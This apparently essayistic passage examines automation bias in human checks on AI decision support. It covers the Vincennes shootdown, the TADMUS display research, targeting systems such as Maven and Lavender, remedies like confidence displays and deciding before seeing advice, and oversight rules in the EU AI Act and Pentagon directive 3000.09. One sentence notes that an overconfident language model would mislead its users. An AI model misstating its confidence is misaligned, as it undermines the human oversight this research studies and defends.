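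The protection a human provides will probably decline, because more of what commanders know now reaches them through computers, and better machines can make people less careful. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose a machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its users catch half of the errors. Errors then get through in 5 per cent of cases. If an improved machine is wrong 1 per cent of the time but its users catch only a tenth of the errors, errors get through in 0.9 per cent of cases. The whole system is much safer, even though the human check now does very little.

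A defender of human control can accept nearly all of this and still argue that even a weak check prevents some harm. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations to fire, of which 20 are wrong, and operators reject a third of the wrong ones, roughly as Skitka's students did. The operators would prevent about seven wrong attacks and allow about 13. They would also reject some correct recommendations, but a commander can often look again at an aircraft that nobody shot down.

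Operators can also check a machine without a second set of sensors, as Petrov did by asking whether the attack it reported was plausible. The endoscopists show that people can do this routinely in the right conditions. How much protection operators give depends on their time, information and practice, all of which armed forces can change.

This reply seems right about what people can do, but it doesn't answer Danzig's main warning, which was about designers who count on the operator. If the designers in the example take less care because a person will check the system, and wrong recommendations rise from 20 to 40, operators who catch a third of them will let 27 through, more than the 20 from the original system with nobody checking. Danzig wanted engineers to build in safeguards from the start and to have outside teams try to make the system fail, which would be sensible even if operators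 were quite good at catching errors.

### AI decision support in war

Armed forces now use decision-support systems on a large scale. Ukraine has several that combine battlefield data and recommend actions. The American Maven Smart System uses computer vision and other software to help identify targets. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, about 20 people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A much smaller staff probably has fewer chances to notice a mistake, although the 2,000 were not all checking one another's work.

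Israel's Lavender system became the best-known example in 2024, when journalists reported that it generated potential targets in Gaza and that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, citing later reporting, say operators probably had more than seconds to decide. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

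These accounts point to different faults. If operators approved names within seconds, they barely checked them, and automation bias is a plausible concern. If commanders knowingly accepted a certain risk of error, a wrongly chosen target could result from that policy even if everyone understood the system. Giving operators more time might then achieve little, because they would still be applying the commanders' threshold for acceptable risk.

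In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, relying on a press report from March, write that senior commanders received information in minutes that used to take hours or days, and that such systems helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. Their account doesn't give the time officers spent on each recommendation or the number they rejected, and it links no mistaken strike to an AI output. The speed is a reason to ask how officers checked the outputs, but it isn't evidence that the checks failed, because a system may save hours by finding and sorting information and still leave officers as much time to think as before.

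The experiments are only a rough guide to military targeting. The West Point cadets could compare each of the easier aircraft with a printed guide, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. A targeting officer may have to judge whether a building is still in military use from information that the system has already selected. The officer is also likely to get poorer feedback than people in a laboratory. An officer who approves a strike may never learn who was in the building, and so may be unable to find out how often the recommendations are wrong.

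## What makes an output harder to misunderstand, and what do the rules require?

An officer who never learns whether earlier recommendations were right can judge the next one only from what is on the screen. The US Navy spent much of the 1990s studying whether a better screen prevents mistakes, after two disasters in the Persian Gulf. The Vincennes had shot down an airliner, and the frigate USS Stark had lost 37 sailors in May 1987 to missiles from an Iraqi jet that its crew did not fire on. A remedy that only made crews slower to shoot might have saved the airliner, but it would have left ships like the Stark in more danger.

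Carlucci had announced that the Navy would modify the Aegis displays, but the climb indicator that Crowe recommended seems to have come slowly. In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) described an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending as a unique feature of their experimental display. They wrote that officers using conventional systems still had to infer this. They may not have had every version of Aegis in mind, but the arrow was evidently not standard eight years after the shootdown.

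Their display came out of Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme on displays and training. According to McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, the Office of Naval Research sponsored the programme in response to the Vincennes and Stark incidents.

### What other experienced officers got wrong

The TADMUS researchers began by watching experienced officers work through simulated peacekeeping missions near a coast, using existing displays. The officers mixed up track numbers, for example recalling 7003 as 7033. They remembered climbing aircraft as descending and attributed one aircraft's actions to another. Some kept their first assessment of an aircraft for the whole scenario, regardless of new information.

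The rival accounts of the Vincennes rely on these errors, and other officers made them in a simulator, where they were not under fire. That points to the interface more than to one crew. But Morrison and colleagues list the kinds of error without saying how often each occurred, and researchers who knew about the Vincennes would have been looking for these errors.

An earlier analysis of how such officers think also shaped the design. When they assessed a situation, 87 per cent of their exchanges of information involved matching events to something they had met before, and 12 per cent involved building a new explanation. They chose what to do almost entirely by recognising a tactic that fitted the rules of engagement. An officer who works this way will be quick and usually right, but is likely to go wrong when an unfamiliar situation resembles a familiar one.

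### The TADMUS display

The designers tried to show information the ship already had in a form that left users less to remember and calculate. They decided not to filter the data or automate the decision.

Besides the arrow, the display had a side view that plotted an aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship. Each time an officer selected an aircraft, the view replayed its path, so the officer did not have to remember earlier figures. A row of buttons showed the main figures for the most urgent aircraft. Holding down part of a button brought up past alerts, labelled with their age instead of the clock time because officers wanted to know how old they were. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, what was still unknown, and the assumptions needed to accept the assessment. For instance, to call an aircraft a threat, an officer might have to assume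 that it carried a weapon.

Eight expert teams tested an earlier version in four crowded scenarios each, two with the prototype beside the usual displays and two without it. The order varied between teams. With the prototype, teams sent significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified significantly more of the critical contacts early, and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats. Observers who checked once a minute found the officers attending to the prototype 66 per cent of the time.

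This is encouraging evidence for the display as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the arrow helped, because the researchers lacked the resources to test the parts separately. The tested version also had coloured squares showing how closely an aircraft matched templates of known threats. The officers disliked the squares and did not use them as intended, so the designers dropped them. That was probably wise, because a crew that expects an attack is already inclined to see a resemblance to one.

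None of the three headline results counts attacks on harmless aircraft, the error that prompted the programme. More defensive actions are an improvement if crews direct them only at real threats, but a display that made crews readier to act against everything would also raise that number. The experiment was too small to settle the matter anyway. Suppose crews with the old displays attacked a harmless aircraft in one run out of 20. The 16 runs without the prototype would then contain no such attack

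0.95¹⁶ ≈ 44 per cent

of the time, and a display that abolished the error completely would look no better.

### Trends, sources and ages

A trend indicator shows at a glance how a reading is changing, so users don't have to remember an earlier number and subtract. It takes up some screen space and can show a false trend when the underlying readings are unreliable, as the speed arrow on Air France 447 probably did. A designer can reduce that risk by blanking the arrow when the readings are poor, provided users don't mistake the blank for level flight.

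Labels need different treatment, because a label such as "F-14" or "suspicious" looks equally solid whether it rests on ten pieces of evidence or one. Adding the source and age of the evidence takes only a few words, as in "F-14, from one Mode II reply, four minutes ago". A face-recognition lead could be described just as briefly. An email that read "most similar face in a search of 38 million, from a phone photograph of a screen" would have given the investigator in Robert Dillon's case a much better idea of what he had than "93% match".

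No experiment described here isolates the effect of either change, so the case for them rests on how people make the errors. The case is strong for trends, since the TADMUS officers misremembered climbs as descents. It is weaker for sources and ages, which a user has to notice and then think about. People also tend to leave out the source when they talk, so an officer who reads a fully labelled display may still just say "F-14" to the captain.

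### Information that can contradict the output

Philosophers call information that counts against a conclusion a defeater. Designers can apply this idea by listing the ways a system could produce a wrong output and supplying a signal that would expose each one. For example, if a model might fail on cases unlike those it learned from, a second program can flag unusual cases. If a risk score might mark an honest family as fraudulent, the official using it needs independent records about the family.

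The Vincennes had a schedule of commercial flights on board that could have corrected the crew, but using it required converting times in the middle of a gun battle. An operator checked the schedule and missed Flight 655, partly because the four time zones used in the area confused him. The flight had also left 27 minutes late.

Making such information available is therefore not enough. In the closest experiment, Skitka's students often followed wrong instructions even with a correct gauge or map on the same screen. They had to look for the contradiction themselves. A better design would compare the two sources and interrupt the user when the two conflict, but nobody seems to have repeated Skitka's experiment with only that change.

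Warnings that interrupt users take time, and when errors are rare, most of that time can go to checking correct outputs. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and a warning appears on 12 of the 20 but also on 10 per cent of the 980 correct ones. Users will see 110 warnings, of which about 11 per cent are justified. At five minutes per check, they will spend more than nine hours to catch at most 12 errors. That time is well spent if each error would put someone in jail, but probably not if each would misfile a receipt. Users who find that about nine in ten warnings are false may also stop checking, as they do with other alarms.

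Defeaters also work only for errors that somebody foresaw, and they leave users dependent on whatever produces the warnings.

### Making people decide before they see the advice

Buçinca and colleagues ran the best-known test of this remedy in 2021. Their 199 participants tried to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient, mostly with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before the AI's recommendation appeared, while others had to wait for it or click to request it. Taken together, these designs led people to follow wrong advice less often than designs that showed the recommendation and an explanation at once. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that picks the version its customers prefer is likely to pick one that reduces over-reliance less.

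Later work suggests that the remedy may reduce reliance on good advice as well as bad. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. They took no longer to finish the task, but they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

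Making people less likely to accept every answer helps only when the AI is inaccurate. If an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, and commitment makes people ten percentage points less likely to accept its answer in every case, they will reject one more wrong answer and nine more right ones. The actual harm is smaller, because some people who don't accept the AI's right answer will have reached it themselves. Still, commitment suits experts who can judge a case well without help far better than it suits beginners.

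Horowitz and Kahn's participants also identified each aircraft before they saw any advice, but no group saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first made a difference.

Deciding first also requires that the person see the evidence before the machine's output. Military practice may be moving away from that. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes revised American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But a person monitoring an action that a machine has already begun can't commit to a judgement beforehand and can only agree or object.

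### Showing confidence and reasons

Knowing a machine's average reliability does little to help someone decide whether to believe it now. In McGuirl and Sarter (2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator with a computer that advised them on ice building up on the aircraft. Half knew only the computer's overall reliability. The other half also saw its confidence level at each moment, and they had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working.

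That is stronger evidence than most remedies have, because it covers what happened to the aircraft as well as what the pilots believed. The result depends on the confidence figure being informative. An overconfident language model would mislead its users, although they might learn to discount its confidence if it were always too high by the same amount.

Explanations have a less consistent record. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2021), explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced over-reliance in some conditions. In their five studies, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI, and the result depended on how much effort the explanation saved them in checking the AI's answer.

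The two findings are consistent if the useful explanations are those a person can quickly check against something else. A person can follow a line drawn through a maze and see whether it crosses a wall, and an officer can see the path climb in the TADMUS side view. For most patients, a page of fluent reasoning about a medical diagnosis is harder to check than the diagnosis itself, so it mainly adds length. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, added length raised confidence without improving judgement.

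### Training and qualification

The last TADMUS experiment was to combine the display with training. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) sets out the plan, which gives an idea of the time required. All the training methods the programme had developed would have taken about 12½ hours. The researchers cut this to 5½ hours: two and a half hours at a computer on decision-making, half an hour on teamwork, and two and a half hours of practice scenarios with reviews. For a six-person team that is 33 hours of working time, not counting another 45 minutes for the captain and the tactical action officer to learn the display.

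The reviews after each practice run may be the most valuable part. An instructor used the display to replay the scenario, pausing at difficult moments to show the team what had really been happening. An operator who had reported that an aircraft was descending, for example, would see that it had been climbing. People often don't get this kind of feedback on the job.

Johnston and colleagues report that earlier experiments in the programme had found that the display and the training each improved performance on its own. Their own experiment could not easily have shown which did more, because it compared eight teams that had neither with eight that had both. Only five teams, in a pilot study, used the display without the training. The researchers had also struggled to get observers to agree on how well a team had done.

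Teaching people about their own errors is cheaper, but it only partly worked for Skitka's students. Teaching a method has worked better, as with the gynaecologists who learned to use natural frequencies.

Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, and the history of Tesla's Autopilot shows what happens without them. Drivers often get driver-assistance features with a new car or an overnight update, with written notes and no test. Kahn and colleagues cite studies which found that drivers could misunderstand a system after only a few trips, and that people who had first used a more capable system carried their trust over to less capable ones. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and updated the software to make warnings more prominent and eventually suspend Autopilot for drivers who kept ignoring them. The update came with a text summary that drivers could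 skip. The road-safety regulator opened a new investigation four months later.

Updates are a problem for trained users too, because a change to the software can make what they learned incorrect. Kahn and colleagues want designers to keep their approach consistent across versions and to explain any departure from it to people who learned an earlier version. A training certificate is good evidence of understanding only for the version its holder trained on.

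### Testing with the people who will use it

An engineer who designed a display is one of the worst people to test whether it is clear. Test users should have the ordinary training for the job, a realistic number of other tasks, and no advance knowledge of what kind of trouble is coming. The Aegis tests of the 1980s did not meet the last condition.

Rare misreadings demand a great many tests. If trained operators misread a display once in 100 readings, they will still get through 300 readings without a mistake about 5 per cent of the time:

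0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

At the usual 95% confidence level, 300 correct readings in a row support a claim that the error rate is below one in 100. A claim of below one in 1,000 needs about 3,000. If each simulated run included ten altitude readings, that would take 300 runs, and the eight TADMUS teams completed 32. Even more would be needed in practice, because team members repeat each other's mistakes and so their readings are not independent.

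A laboratory also can't reproduce the fear of being killed. In one early experiment with tactical teams, training changed their performance, but the results were inconclusive about whether the level of stress did. Stress may matter less than people assume, or exercises may not be very stressful. Tests can at least include sources of stress that are easy to create, such as noise, several urgent tasks at once and too little time.

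### Which remedies would have helped the Vincennes

| What went wrong, or may have | Remedy most likely to expose it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The crew linked a stray military code to the airliner | Show the age of the reply and the distance it came from | The distances may have differed little at first |
| An operator may have read out the A-6's data | Alert users when a track number changes, and show where the aircraft is | Another alert on a busy console |
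| Someone misremembered an altitude or confused it with range | A trend arrow or a plotted path | The operator still has to look |
| Officers accepted a spoken report of a descent | Put the arrow on the large screen in front of them | Competes with the gun battle for attention |
| An operator missed the flight in the schedule | Match the schedule to radar tracks automatically, in one time zone | Must allow for late departures |

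The arrow would have reinforced the track-number error. If Rogers was right that the A-6 was descending, an operator who typed 4474 would have seen an arrow correctly pointing down and reported the descent with more confidence. Showing the selected aircraft's position would have exposed the mistake at once, because the A-6 was more than 100 miles away.

Better labelling of the identification code would have helped earliest, before the crew had spent minutes thinking of the aircraft as an F-14. Showing the distance between the aircraft and the range gate might not have been enough. The gate stayed over the airfield for about 90 seconds, during which an aircraft flying at 300 knots would cover 7½ miles. The mismatch would have been slight if the military reply came early in that interval and obvious if it came late. The age of the reply would have become more informative as the minutes passed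 without another.

Asking the crew to commit to a judgement would probably have done harm, because they had already made one. They needed something closer to the TADMUS panel, which lists the evidence for and against. It would have listed one military reply, several minutes old, and the aircraft's silence and course as evidence of a threat. The evidence against would have been a civil code, a climb, a commercial air corridor and the absence of radar emissions. A captain who saw both lists could still have decided to fire.

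### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act now addresses users' understanding directly. It sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software that identifies people at a distance by their faces and software that public authorities use to decide who receives benefits. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it would not cover a European counterpart of Aegis or Maven.

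Article 13 requires the company that develops a high-risk system, called the provider, to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people and explain how to interpret its output.

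Article 14 requires the system's design to enable the people who oversee it to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The experiments suggest that awareness is not enough, since Skitka's students knew that their computer made mistakes and followed it anyway.

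Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote identification by face, which is that nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Pairs of students watching the same screen did no better than individuals, so the rule's value depends on the checks being separate. Two officers who compare the same two photographs may see the same resemblance. EU or national law can also exempt policing, migration and border control where the requirement is considered disproportionate, and the known wrongful arrests occurred in policing.

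Providers must usually assess their own systems for compliance before selling them, although some biometric systems need an outside assessor. Providers must also keep technical documentation that regulators can demand. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act does not specify what share of users must interpret an output correctly, or under what conditions. A provider could apparently satisfy much of Article 13 with a clear manual that the organisation's lawyers understand, even if the person using the system has never opened it. Article 14 is harder to satisfy with documentation alone. The Dutch officials who saw only that an application was "suspicious" could not have interpreted that label correctly, and a similar system would probably violate Article 14 if that article were in force.

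The duties do not yet apply to these systems. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, the National Law Review reported. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

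American weapons come under a different rule, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous ones, for which a person selects the targets. For both, the interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

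The 1988 version of Aegis might well have met the directive's requirement for an understandable interface. The directive's only example of such an interface is one that shows which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. Feedback on the system's status is also different from a clear picture of the target. But the interface's broader stated purpose is to help operators make informed decisions about attacking targets. A strict tester could cite that purpose to reject a console that leaves the operator to work out whether an aircraft is climbing, while a lenient one could accept the console because the directive sets no standard for error rate, reading time or workload.

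The military services have to design these interfaces, test them realistically and certify that operators have the training to exercise appropriate judgement. They must also review that training periodically so that operators and commanders understand what a system can and can't do in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's testing office, which is outside the programme but in the same department, judges whether the systems it oversees have met the standards. Article 13 of the European law mostly lacks an outside examiner of this kind.

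Fully autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons don't, and neither do human-supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". It also says that a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.

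The directive's scope may matter more than its wording, because it applies only to weapons. Software that finds and ranks targets, then passes them to people who fire a separate weapon, arguably falls outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating that whole chain of software as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. If the directive does not cover Maven, it requires an understandable console for the officer who launches a missile but not for the officer who chose the target from a list.

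The 2023 text is overdue for revision. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one since, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid revision could endanger American and allied troops. He asked how the secretary would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited how far commanders and operators could use their judgement.

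Annual reviews could improve the rule if they drew on evidence about operators' mistakes, but somebody has to collect it. The Government Accountability Office, the auditor that criticised Aegis testing in 1988, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects for a report in October 2026. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, and officials on four said their system's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. The office that helps teach those principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled three of the posts by February 2026.
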